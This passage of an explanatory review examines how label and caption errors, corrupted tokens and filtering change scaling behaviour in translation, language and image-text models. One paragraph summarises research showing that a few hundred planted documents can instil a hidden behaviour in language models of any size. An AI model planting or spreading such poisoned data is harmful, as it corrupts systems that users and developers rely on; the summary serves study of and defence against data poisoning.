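A single dataset size can't show whether more data would eventually repair the damage. For that, researchers have to add errors at several sizes and compare the curves. Subramanyam and colleagues did this for language models and fitted the results with the usual scaling law plus one extra factor in the data term:

$$L(N,D,Q) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}\,Q^{\gamma}}$$

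The extra factor contains $Q$, the quality of the data, which the researchers defined as the share of training samples without added errors, and $\gamma$, which measures how much the loss depends on that quality. They trained models on three amounts of data, with errors in 0 to 50 percent of the samples (seven levels), and ran each combination three times. In each damaged sample, they altered half the tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), so three quarters of the text was still intact at $Q = 0.5$.

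| | English–German translation | Ordinary language modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts of data | 0.5, 1 and 2 million sentence pairs | 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens |
| Damage to a sample | half the tokens blanked out | half the tokens swapped for random ones |
| Fitted $\beta$ | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Fitted $\gamma$ | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| $\gamma/\beta$ | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Subramanyam and colleagues point out that both values of $\gamma$ are well below 1 and conclude that models tolerate moderate corruption better than classical theory suggests. But the number to compare with the theory is $\gamma/\beta$, as their own derivation implies. The data term can be rewritten as

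$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}} = \frac{B}{\left(D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}\right)^{\beta}}$$

so $D$ samples of quality $Q$ are worth $D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}$ clean ones. For language modelling the exponent is 1, which means that a dataset with half its documents damaged is worth half as much as a clean one. The damaged documents contributed about nothing, although half of each was genuine text, and a filter that deleted them would have cost nothing. In translation, a damaged pair was worth about a quarter of a clean one. The gap between the tasks may have more to do with the damage than with the tasks, because a blank is easier to ignore than a wrong word.

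The formula also assumes that errors affect only the data term, so the harm they do disappears as data grows. If so, the gap in loss between the clean and the half-damaged data should shrink about 2.5-fold with every tenfold increase in data. In the published language-modelling results, the gap shrank from 0.30 to 0.13 between 0.1 and 1 billion tokens, roughly as expected, but only to 0.087 at 10 billion, where the fitted law predicts 0.050. Some of the damage may therefore remain however much data is added, but three dataset sizes and one small model are too few to establish this.

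Experiments on a larger scale point the same way. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained English-to-German translation models on up to 512 million sentence pairs. They used a slightly different formula,

$$L(D) = a\left(\frac{1}{D} + C\right)^{p}$$

in which $D$ is the number of sentence pairs in millions, $p$ sets the slope of the curve, $a$ shifts it up or down, and $C$ determines the loss that remains when data is unlimited.

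The first experiment used errors that were already in the data. ParaCrawl, a collection of sentence pairs from multilingual websites, had about 750 million pairs after some basic cleaning, and one filter kept about 300 million of these. Training on filtered pairs gave a lower loss at any given dataset size, but the slope was the same, and with enough data both versions reached the same final loss. The fitted constants imply that matching a given number of filtered pairs takes up to 1.8 times as many unfiltered ones, so more data can clearly substitute for filtering. Filtering has a drawback when raw data is scarce, because this filter discards three pairs in five. With 10 million raw pairs, the formula predicts a loss of 1.43 for training on all of them and 1.54 for training on the 4 million that pass the filter. In that case, filtering saves computing time but reduces accuracy.

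Bansal and colleagues then damaged clean data themselves. They changed a tenth of the characters at random, deleted 15 percent of the words, and shuffled a tenth of the sentences so that these no longer matched their translations. They did this separately to the English input and the German output. The slope again stayed the same, but this time the fitted curves levelled off at different losses, about 0.87 for clean data, 1.00 with damaged input and 1.98 with damaged output. Bansal and colleagues conclude that more data can't always offset the noise, but leave open whether a larger model could.

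These errors permanently raise the loss even though they are random. One likely reason is that the loss measures probabilities, and a model trained on garbled German sets aside some probability for garbled German even when the test sentences are clean. Damaged input does much less harm, since a model can learn to read garbled English without having to write it. Random errors can therefore raise the floor of a scaling law too, if they are in the text that the model learns to produce.

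Bansal and colleagues distinguish these random errors from ones that depend on the sentence, as when "cat" always becomes "dog". To study the second kind, they had another model translate clean German sentences into English, then trained on the resulting pairs. Such a model makes the same mistakes repeatedly, for example on topics missing from its training data. This time the slope changed, with the exponent falling from about 0.28 to 0.19, whereas random damage to the English side had not changed it. While data is the limiting factor, halving the loss takes about 12 times as much data at the higher exponent and 38 times as much at the lower one. The final loss was also worse. A larger translating model improved the other constants but not the slope. Machine translations also differ from human writing in style and variety, so mistakes may not account for the whole change.

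### Artificial errors and errors from the web

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) directly compared invented and real errors in image classification by building matching datasets of each. They searched the web for images by category name and had three to five people judge whether each result belonged to its category, collecting about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images. To create the real errors, they replaced between 0 and 80 percent of the images in two well-labelled collections with web images that the judges had rejected, and kept the original labels. For the invented errors, they changed the same shares of labels at random.

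The web errors generally did less harm than the random ones. Networks trained from scratch on the first collection, which had 100 categories of everyday things, averaged 65 percent accuracy across the ten error levels with web errors and 58 percent with random ones. On the second collection, which had 196 models of car, they averaged 78 and 54 percent. The difference vanished on the everyday categories when the networks had already been trained on clean ImageNet images. Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors are milder because the wrong images look like the right ones or are related to them in meaning.

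The way they tested the networks may be another reason. If a search for "tortoise" returns tortoise-shell glasses, a network that trains on the result may learn to call such glasses tortoises, but its score won't drop if the test has no pictures of glasses. A random flip, by contrast, moves an image from one tested category to another. Rolnick and colleagues saw the same effect when they diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labelled pictures from a different collection. Accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10 itself, and it didn't fall at all when the extra images were random dots. Jiang and colleagues' finding that web errors do less harm therefore applies to tests limited to 100 categories or 196 types of car. A general-purpose model has no such limit, because users can show it anything.

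Web errors were also harder to correct. Jiang and colleagues devised a training method that gives more weight to images whose labels the network fits easily. With half the labels wrong, it raised accuracy on the everyday categories by 16.3 points when the errors were random, but by only 2.4 when they came from the web. Networks trained on random errors typically learn the real categories first and memorise the wrong labels later, so a developer can stop training in between. With web errors this pattern was much weaker, and on the cars it nearly disappeared. A wrong label that resembles a right one is hard to detect, both for the network and for a filter that relies on it.

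So the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much damage the errors do. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reports a similar finding for two ways of labelling the same 100 ImageNet categories, with a CLIP model and by matching captions to category names. The two sets of labels were about equally accurate, but the CLIP labels produced clearly better classifiers.

### Errors that all point the same way

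Machine translation provides an extreme example of errors that all follow the same pattern. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) added several kinds of bad sentence pairs to a clean German–English collection. Their system trained on the clean data alone scored 27.2 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Adding as many randomly mismatched pairs as there were clean ones lowered the score to 25.3. Adding pairs in which the "English" was a copy of the German sentence lowered it to 17.6 with only 5 percent as many bad pairs as clean ones, and to 3.2 with equal numbers. At 20 percent, the system returned 60 percent of its test sentences untranslated.

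Mismatched pairs are each wrong in a different way, so a model learns little from them, whereas untranslated pairs all reinforce the same simple rule of copying the input. Khayrallah and Koehn also classified 200 pairs from the raw ParaCrawl data by hand and found that 41 percent were mismatched and only 4 percent were untranslated, though the untranslated pairs were much more harmful. This difference may also help explain why Bansal and colleagues could train on "unfiltered" ParaCrawl data without lasting harm to performance. Their basic cleaning included a check that each sentence was in the right language, which should catch most copies. By contrast, when Khayrallah and Koehn added the raw crawl to an equal amount of clean data, the score dropped from 27.2 to 17.3. A light filter that removes the most harmful type of error may therefore prevent most of the damage.

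Meaningless text has a similar effect. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained small language models on data that was up to 20 percent random tokens, drawn mostly evenly from the whole vocabulary. At 20 percent, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1 percent, and accuracy on four text-classification tasks was essentially unchanged. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, instead inserted random tokens into the middle of documents and varied how many different tokens they drew from. The fewer they used, the more often training failed, with the loss rising sharply and not recovering. The choice of tokens made almost no difference.

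Larger models broke down more often in these tests, especially those with more layers. A 35-layer model failed in 15 percent of runs when only 5 percent of its data was noise drawn from five tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tested a known change to the architecture, which keeps certain internal values from growing too large, on a smaller model. It prevented every failure, even with 70 percent noise. The breakdowns therefore seem to be more an engineering problem than a limit on what models can learn from noisy data. Cleaning the data still gave the lowest loss.

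All these experiments describe errors as a percentage of the data, but when someone plants errors deliberately, their number can matter more than their percentage, so adding good examples may not dilute them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of documents meant to instil a hidden behaviour. A few hundred such documents worked about equally well at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

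Extra clean text can counteract a wrong example only if it bears on the same point. Most of the additional text that the larger models were trained on was probably irrelevant to the planted behaviour, so it did nothing to counteract it. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the research, cautions that the behaviours were simple and low-stakes, and that more complicated ones may not follow the same pattern. Ordinary mistakes in web captions are also not designed for a model to pick up, and they may need many more repetitions to have an effect. But if no other caption contradicts a mistake, then, as with the planted documents, a larger scrape helps only if it adds captions that are correct on the same point.

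## Image-text models trained on ever larger web collections

Scraped captions contain an unknown mixture of errors, so researchers have also tested scale directly by training on web collections of different sizes and comparing the results. ALIGN remains the standard example. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, cites it as a demonstration that enough noisy alt text can rival hand-labelled images.

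### ALIGN's test of size against quality

Jia and colleagues' best-known result is a near tie between ALIGN and CLIP in zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. ALIGN scored 76.4 percent and CLIP 76.2 percent. ALIGN was trained on 1.8 billion lightly filtered image-text pairs, four and a half times as many as the 400 million that OpenAI had selected more deliberately for CLIP.

The image encoders in ALIGN and CLIP differ in design, and ALIGN trained for longer, processing about 20 billion pairs, counting repeats, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP. Comparing their scores therefore doesn't measure how much extra data is needed to make up for noise. Jia and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the test images from ALIGN's training data, so its score doesn't come from memorising them.

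A smaller experiment compares size and quality more directly. Jia and colleagues trained the same network on Conceptual Captions, Google's cleaned set of about 3 million pairs, and on random samples of ALIGN's data. They tested it on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. In one test, the model has to match a photograph to one of its captions from among those for 5,000 photographs, and in another it has to find the photograph that goes with a caption. In a third test, on ImageNet, the model labels an image by finding the most similar labelled image and copying its label. The table gives the percentage of correct first choices.

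| Training data | Caption for a photograph | Photograph for a caption | ImageNet label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million cleaned pairs | 18.9 | 15.5 | 48.7 |
| 3 million noisy pairs | 8.1 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| 6 million noisy pairs | 15.8 | 11.9 | 47.9 |
| 12 million noisy pairs | 23.8 | 17.5 | 51.4 |

On all three tests, the noisy data starts to give better scores than the cleaned data at between 6 and 12 million pairs, so one clean pair is worth between two and four noisy ones. If scores rise steadily between those two sizes on a logarithmic scale, one clean pair is worth about 2.6, 3.1 and 2.3 noisy pairs on the three tests. This is good evidence for the substitution reading at this scale.

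The result is also compatible with errors averaging out. Under Pareek and colleagues' theory of swapped captions, the ratio would be 2.6 if 38 percent of the noisy captions belonged to other images. But the experiment can't show that errors cancelled, because a sample of 12 million pairs also contains more kinds of things than one of 3 million. Cleaning had narrowed the coverage of Conceptual Captions further by replacing names with more general words.

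The choice of network matters too. It was large for such small datasets, and it went through the cleaned set around 500 times, enough to start memorising it. A much smaller network scored 22.1 on the cleaned set in the first test, compared with 18.9 for the large one. Using 22.1 as the score to match raises the ratio from 2.6 to about 3.5. The large network probably started memorising the small noisy samples too, so extra data of any quality might have produced part of the improvement between 3 and 12 million pairs.

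The ratio also may not hold for larger datasets. Between 3 and 12 million pairs, each doubling added about 8 points to the first test. When Jia and colleagues went from a tenth of ALIGN's data (about 180 million pairs) to all of it, the score rose only from 52.0 to 55.4. Any method of cleaning that added 3.4 points to the lower score would match the gain from ten times the data. The smaller network gained even less from the full set, 0.7 points, so the size of the network is one reason for the flattening. Nobody had a cleaned set of 180 million pairs with which to measure how much of the remaining flattening was due to noise.

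### How OpenAI selected CLIP's data

CLIP is weak evidence for training on uncurated data because OpenAI selected its training data. OpenAI started from a list of 500,000 search terms: every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, common two-word phrases, the titles of popular articles, and all the entries of WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. It then looked for image-text pairs whose text contained one of these terms and kept at most about 20,000 pairs per term.

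OpenAI never released the dataset, but Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, reconstructed the procedure and applied it to Common Crawl. About half of the English captions contained at least one term from the list, which left 1.6 billion pairs. About 114,000 terms had no matches, while 16,000 terms, or 3 percent of the list, accounted for 94.5 percent of all matches. The word "photo" appeared 54 million times.

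The cap of 20,000 evens this out. If $n_j$ is the number of captions in the pool that contain term $j$, the procedure keeps a caption with probability

$$1 - \prod_j \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{20{,}000}{n_j}\right)\right)$$

where the product runs over all the terms in that caption. A caption that matches only "photo" has about one chance in 2,700 of staying in the dataset. If it also contains the name of a bird that occurs in fewer than 20,000 captions, it is certain to stay. This reduced the pool to 400 million pairs.

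Xu and colleagues then trained the same small network on several versions of the data and measured its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Each training run used 12.8 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats.

| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, all languages | 1.1 billion | 54.1 |
| Raw, English only | 400 million | 57.4 |
| Matched to the list | 400 million | 60.8 |
| Matched to the list, whole pool | 1.6 billion | 61.9 |
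| Matched and capped | 400 million | 65.5 |
| OpenAI's own data | 400 million | 63.4 |

Using the whole pool instead of a quarter of it added 1.1 points, and capping it to a quarter of its size added another 3.6. At this training budget, the choice of pairs mattered more than their number. The uncapped pool gave better results for models of car (77.0 against 70.7 percent) but much worse ones for species of bird (50.8 against 63.4). Presumably the web has plenty of captioned cars, and the cap removes some useful ones along with the clutter.

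More data helped when Xu and colleagues kept the subjects balanced. They used the same cap to build a set of 1 billion pairs from a larger crawl, which added examples of rare subjects, and ImageNet accuracy rose to 67.3 percent. A set of 2.5 billion pairs with a looser cap, which mostly added examples of common subjects, reached 67.6 percent. With a larger network, the three capped sets gave 76.2, 79.0 and 79.2 percent. The first increase in size clearly helped, but the second made little difference on ImageNet, and average accuracy over 26 tests fell slightly with the larger network, from 70.2 to 69.8 percent.

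OpenAI's procedure uses only the text, so it doesn't check whether a caption fits its picture. A photograph of tortoise-shell glasses with the caption "tortoise" would pass, and the cap favours captions with rare words. CLIP's accuracy therefore suggests that a model can tolerate many mismatched captions if the dataset covers a wide range of subjects fairly evenly. This is some evidence that scale can make up for noise, but not that developers can do without curation.

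### Scaling up with LAION

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that most outside researchers who want to reproduce CLIP use LAION's public collections because OpenAI kept its data private. LAION's volunteers built these collections differently from OpenAI's, using one of OpenAI's CLIP models to score each scraped pair and dropping the pairs whose text didn't seem to fit the image. LAION's data therefore partly reflects what CLIP had already learned from the data OpenAI selected.

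In 2023, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained networks of five sizes on 80 million, 400 million and 2.3 billion LAION pairs, and compared them with three of OpenAI's CLIP models. They fitted the formula

$$\text{error} = \beta\, C^{\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the compute used in training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ is negative, so that the error falls as compute grows.

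| Test | $\alpha$, LAION's data | $\alpha$, OpenAI's data | Fall in error with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | −0.11 | −0.16 | 22% against 31% |
| Finding MSCOCO photographs | −0.08 | −0.05 | 17% against 11% |

More compute reduced errors on both tests with both kinds of data, but models improved faster at recognising categories with OpenAI's data and at finding photographs with LAION's. A network trained on LAION's 2.3 billion pairs scored 75.2 percent on ImageNet, almost matching the 75.5 percent of OpenAI's model of the same design, which was trained on only 400 million pairs. On MSCOCO, the LAION model had the right photograph among its first five choices 71.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for OpenAI's. The number of LAION pairs needed to match one OpenAI pair therefore depends on the task.

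Cherti and colleagues suspect that the selection methods caused this difference. OpenAI's search terms may have favoured ImageNet, which is plausible because ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet and OpenAI's list includes all of WordNet. LAION's filter keeps pairs whose text and image match, which is also what a retrieval test measures. The evidence for different slopes is fairly weak, since the line for OpenAI's data was fitted to three models. The formula also has no constant term for the error that remains at unlimited scale, so we can't tell from the fit whether systematic errors have raised this minimum.

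The experiments show that a larger dataset is of little use if training is too short. With 13 billion training pairs or fewer, counting repeats, the two smallest networks did no better on 2.3 billion different pairs than on 400 million, and sometimes did worse. With 34 billion, the larger set was clearly better. Short training may partly explain why Xu and colleagues got so little from their uncapped pool, since they used one of the same small networks and a similar amount of training. But it can't be the whole explanation, because their capped sets of 1 and 2.5 billion pairs improved that network with the same amount of training.

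*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) repeats the comparison with three public datasets of 1.4 billion pairs each. They were a revised version of LAION's data, DataComp, which came out of a project for comparing filters, and DFN, whose makers trained a network to choose pairs. Models trained on DataComp scaled better on ImageNet than those trained on LAION's data, and models trained on DFN scaled better than either group on both ImageNet and MSCOCO retrieval. The ranking was the same for two model designs. So a developer doesn't always have to choose between classification and retrieval, and datasets with equal numbers of pairs can differ in how much a model gains from additional compute.

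### Mixing sources doesn't combine their strengths

A developer who wants more data usually has to take it from more places. Because people on Flickr write different captions from people on Reddit, the weaknesses of different sources might cancel out. *Quality Not Quantity*, a 2022 paper by Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, tested this with six sources of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, a sample of LAION, and a 12-million-pair version of Conceptual Captions.

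The researchers measured robustness, meaning how well a model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs carries over to unusual pictures, such as sketches or objects in odd positions. Earlier research had found that when accuracy on the unusual pictures is plotted against accuracy on the ordinary ones, models trained on the same data source fall on roughly the same line. Training on more data from that source moves a model further along the line. A better source produces a higher line, so a model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs does better on the unusual ones.

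No source was best at everything. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and Reddit on objects in odd positions, and carefully edited sources such as Wikipedia did not always beat lightly filtered ones. When Nguyen and colleagues combined 7.5 million pairs from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting line lay between those for the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs from both did not move the line.

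A simple model explains why. Suppose that training on the first source alone would teach a linear classifier the direction $\theta_1$, and training on the second $\theta_2$. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples from the two sources, the classifier learns

$$\bar\theta = \frac{n_1\theta_1 + n_2\theta_2}{n_1+n_2}$$

plus random error that shrinks as the examples accumulate. Doubling both $n_1$ and $n_2$ reduces the random error but leaves $\bar\theta$ unchanged. Averaging does take place here, but the result is the average of the sources, which is a compromise between their biases and may be no closer to the truth than the better source was.

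These experiments measured robustness, not overall accuracy. A model trained on 30 million mixed pairs may still recognise more pictures of every kind than one trained on 15 million pairs from the better source. The datasets were also small by the standards of 2022. Nguyen and colleagues expect the pattern to hold at larger sizes, because the lines in earlier work did not depend on dataset size, but lacked the computing power to check.

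### From 10 to 100 billion pairs

The largest test so far comes from Google. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs in many languages and removed little besides harmful images and personal information. They used a variant of CLIP's method to train networks of three sizes on the full set and on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. Every run processed 100 billion pairs in total, so training covered the smallest set a hundred times and the full set once. The table gives results for the largest network, in percent.

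| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Finding a caption for an MSCOCO photograph | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Naming household objects from 63 countries | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Guessing the country of a household photograph | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Preferring "male" to "female" for a random image | 86.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 |

Increasing the training data from 1 to 10 billion image-text pairs improved results on most tests. A further increase to 100 billion made no significant difference ($p = 0.9$) on the standard tests, which mostly show things that are common in Western countries, but it significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity ($p = 0.002$). The middle-sized network also got better at identifying the country where household photographs in the Dollar Street collection were taken, improving from 35.9 to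 41.7 percent. Languages that are rare on the web, such as Telugu, benefited more than common ones.

These gains fit Halevy and colleagues' argument about coverage better than they fit the idea that caption errors average out. If one pair in 100 million shows a particular regional dance, a dataset of 1 billion pairs has ten examples of it and one of 100 billion has a thousand. Dogs were already plentiful in the smallest set. If more data had helped mainly by cancelling caption errors, scores on the standard tests should have risen too, unless errors about common things had already cancelled out by 10 billion pairs. One pass through the largest set may also have been too little training to show its full value, as in Cherti and colleagues' shorter runs.

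On culturally diverse tests, the models improved most at guessing where a photograph came from, after being given ten examples for each place. They improved less at naming the object in the photograph, where the largest network gained only 1.2 points from the last tenfold increase in data. That network was right about 34 percent of the time for the poorest homes and 66 percent for the richest, and this 32-point gap was the same with 1 billion pairs. On another collection, the gap between world regions narrowed from 3.6 to 2.7 points.

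The last row of the table is the clearest case of a bias that scale did not reduce. When Wang and colleagues had the model label random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female", it chose "male" about 85 percent of the time at every dataset size. Its associations between gender and occupations, such as "secretary" and "manager", did not weaken either. A random sample of 1 billion pairs has the same proportions as the 100 billion it came from, so there is no reason to expect the larger set to correct these biases.

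Changing the proportions worked better for rare languages. Seven of them together made up about 0.5 percent of the data. Raising each to 1 percent, without additional scraping, improved results in those languages and slightly worsened them in the others.

Wang and colleagues also compared three English subsets of 5 billion pairs each: one random, one filtered with CLIP, and one filtered with a model they trained themselves. The CLIP-filtered set gave the best results on the standard tests, but both filtered sets did worse than the random one on cultural diversity. This lends some support to the no-filtering reading, because a filter can remove good examples of things it was barely trained on. But the result counts only against these two filters, and the success of rebalancing shows that another kind of curation can help the same groups.

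### Models that write captions

All the models so far only have to rank captions or images. A model that writes captions has a harder task, because it has to reproduce good text, not just recognise it. Kang, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning*, trained such a model on random samples of a public web collection that had not been filtered with CLIP. They scored its captions for MSCOCO photographs with CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions for the same picture. In a second version, they dropped pairs with CLIP scores below a threshold. In a third, they kept every pair but tagged each one by how well its text fitted the image, based on its CLIP score, and asked for well-fitting captions at test time.

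| Pairs before any filtering | 3 million | 10 million | 23 million | 125 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 22.5 | 27.5 | 27.1 | 28.0 |
| Filtered pairs | 22.5 | 29.3 | 32.5 | 34.6 |
| All pairs, with tags (best setting) | 28.9 | 32.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |

Without filtering or tags, the model stopped improving at about 10 million pairs, and twelve times as much data added half a point. The filtered version kept improving, although it had fewer pairs to learn from at every size. The theory of label errors predicts this difference between ranking and writing. A ranking model only has to score the right caption highest, but a writing model learns to produce each kind of caption as often as people post it. More data makes it better at imitating typical alt text, which is often a poor description.

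In the third version, the model did at least as well with all the pairs as with the filtered set, which shows that the discarded pairs contained something useful. The tag indicates whether the caption fits, which the picture alone can't do. But the tag comes from CLIP, so this method still depends on a judgment of the data's quality, which it uses to label pairs instead of filtering them out.

Kang and colleagues also trained the tagged version on the cleaned Conceptual Captions. The 3 million cleaned pairs gave a CIDEr score of 49.3, compared with 35.8 from 125 million noisy pairs, about forty times as many. Yet when a separate CLIP model was used to find the original photograph from the generated caption alone, it succeeded 57 percent of the time with captions from the noisy-data model and 38 percent with those from the clean-data model. The noisy-data model seems to have learned to write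 more specific descriptions, in a style less like that of MSCOCO's annotators. In this comparison, scale made up for noise when captions were judged by how well they identified the picture, but not when they were judged by their similarity to the annotators' captions.

More recent work on models that produce text has concentrated on improving the data. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) notes that models can learn from far fewer images when the captions are long and carefully made. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images, changing only the data and keeping the network, training method and compute fixed. Removing duplicates, filtering, adjusting the mix of subjects and adding artificial examples together raised scores by about 3 points even on a test of reasoning across several images, a skill the training data did not cover. Because the pipeline adds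 new examples as well as filtering, not all of its gains can count as evidence against noisy data.

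## Filtered and unfiltered data compared as computing power grows

A filter changes two things at once. The examples that remain are better on average, but there are fewer of them, so in a training run of a given length the model sees each one more often. If a pool contains $P$ examples, the filter keeps a share $k$ of them, and the model processes $S$ examples in total, then it sees each remaining example

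$$\frac{S}{kP}$$

times. Take a pool of 128 million image-text pairs and a filter that keeps a tenth. In a run of 128 million pairs the model sees each remaining pair ten times, and in a run of 640 million it sees each one fifty times. Without the filter, the figures are one and five.

A model learns less from a good caption on the fiftieth pass than on the first, and at some point it would learn more from a mediocre caption that it hasn't seen before. Whether filtering helps therefore depends on how long the developer can train the model, and the argument against filtering concerns very long training runs.

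### Filtering with a fixed training budget

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) set up a contest between data filters in *DataComp*. They collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, removed unsafe content and near-copies of test images, and blurred faces. Entrants may choose any subset of these pairs, but must all use the same network and training code and process the same number of pairs in training. The contest has four sizes, and in each the number of pairs processed equals the size of the pool, so training without a filter uses every pair once. The table gives average scores on 38 tasks, in percent.

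| Pool size and pairs processed | No filter | LAION's filter | Top 30% by CLIP score | High CLIP score and ImageNet-like image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 13.2 | 13.3 | 17.3 | 14.4 |
| 128 million | 25.8 | 29.2 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| 1.28 billion | 43.7 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| 12.8 billion | 62.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 | 66.3 |

All three filters improved on the raw pool at every size, though LAION's barely did so at the smallest. The combined filter in the last column kept about one pair in nine, so the model saw each of those pairs about nine times. It still gave the best average at the two largest sizes. On ImageNet alone, it led the unfiltered pool by 6.9 points at the largest size, but that score overstates its advantage because the filter selected images that resembled ImageNet's.

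The best filter's lead on the average score grew from 4 points to 10 over the first three sizes, then fell back to 4 at the fourth. The number of passes over the filtered data did not rise, so extra repetition can't explain the fall. The networks got larger, and a larger network may make better use of poor captions, but four sizes and three different networks are too few to tell whether that caused the fall.

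Gadre and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the pool, which made little difference unless the subset was a small fraction of the whole. Repeating pairs a few times therefore did little harm, and the filters' gains came from which pairs they kept. The selection criterion also matters. At 1.28 billion pairs, keeping only captions that mention an ImageNet category raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9 to 56.1 percent but lowered the average retrieval score from 41.9 to 35.2.

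In this contest, the pool grows in proportion to the training budget, so a filter that keeps a tenth of the pool always leads to ten passes over the kept data. For a developer who has already crawled most of the web, the pool can't keep growing with the budget, so the same filter leads to more passes as the budget increases.

### Longer training on the same pool

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered data as computing power grew. They started with DataComp's pool of 128 million image-text pairs and applied LAION's filter, which drops pairs with a CLIP score below 0.28, leaving about 10 percent of the pool. They trained the same small network on 32 to 640 million pairs, counting repeats, and averaged its accuracy over 18 tasks.

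At 128 million pairs processed, the filtered data led by 7.5 points, though by only 3.4 on the contest's 38 tasks. The advantage shrank as training went on, and beyond about 450 million pairs, training on the unfiltered pool produced the better model. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times.

So raw web data can beat a widely used filter, but it did not beat every filter. Goyal and colleagues varied the strictness of a related filter and found that looser filtering worked better for longer runs, though even the longest runs did best with some filtering. According to their fitted curves, the best choice was the top 10 percent of the pool for runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20 percent for runs of 100 to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that.

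They describe the loss of value through repetition with a formula. For examples that the model has not seen before, the error after $n$ examples follows the usual law

$$y = a\,n^{b} + d$$

where $d$ is the error that remains at unlimited scale, $a$ is a constant, and $b$ is a negative number that measures how useful the examples are. At $b = -0.18$, doubling the data removes 12 percent of the error above $d$. At $b = -0.10$, it removes 7 percent. Repetition moves $b$ towards zero:

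$$b_{k+1} = b \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here $b_{k+1}$ is the value on pass $k+1$, and $\tau$ is a half-life, the number of repeats after which an example is half as useful as it was at first.

The fitted values of $b$ ranged from −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool to −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth, and the value for the whole pool was −0.14. Suppose, for illustration, that the half-life of the best tenth is three passes. Its $b$ is then −0.18 on the first pass, −0.14 on the second, −0.11 on the third and −0.09 on the fourth. By the fourth pass, the best tenth is less useful than the fourth-best tenth would be on its first.

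The half-life also depends on the size of the pool. Contrastive training compares each pair with others, and a large pool keeps supplying new comparisons even when the pair itself is a repeat. Goyal and colleagues therefore assume that the half-life grows in proportion to the pool, which would make it 30 passes for all 128 million pairs. On pass $j$, the error above $d$ is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{j}{j-1}\right)^{b_j}$$

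When training grows from 128 million to 640 million pairs, the filtered set goes from 10 passes to 50, and multiplying these factors together gives a reduction of only about 0.6 percent. The whole pool goes from one pass to five, and its error above $d$ falls by about 19 percent. With these numbers, the model trained on the filtered set has almost stopped improving while the model trained on the whole pool is still closing the gap.

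The formula did well in two checks. Goyal and colleagues fitted the constants to each tenth of the pool separately and correctly predicted how models trained on mixtures of those tenths would perform. The formula also fitted the LAION models of Cherti and colleagues, some of which had processed 34 billion pairs. But the crossing point at 450 million pairs is specific to this experiment. The constants come from a single pool size, and if the half-life does grow with the pool, the reversal might take many more passes in a larger one.

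### Raw Common Crawl against five filters

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found that a language model learns almost as much from repeated text as from new text for about four passes over the data. Further repeats help much less.

Mohri and colleagues trained for far more than four passes to find the best result each dataset could give with no limit on computing power. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it.

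| Filter | What it removes | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents that hardly use words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents full of repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that don't appear to be in English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Everything above, by these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
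| DCLM-Baseline | In addition, near-duplicates and documents with a low quality score | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million, 80 million, 330 million and 1 billion parameters on each of the six datasets, for widely varying lengths of time. They measured the average loss on three collections of fairly clean text.

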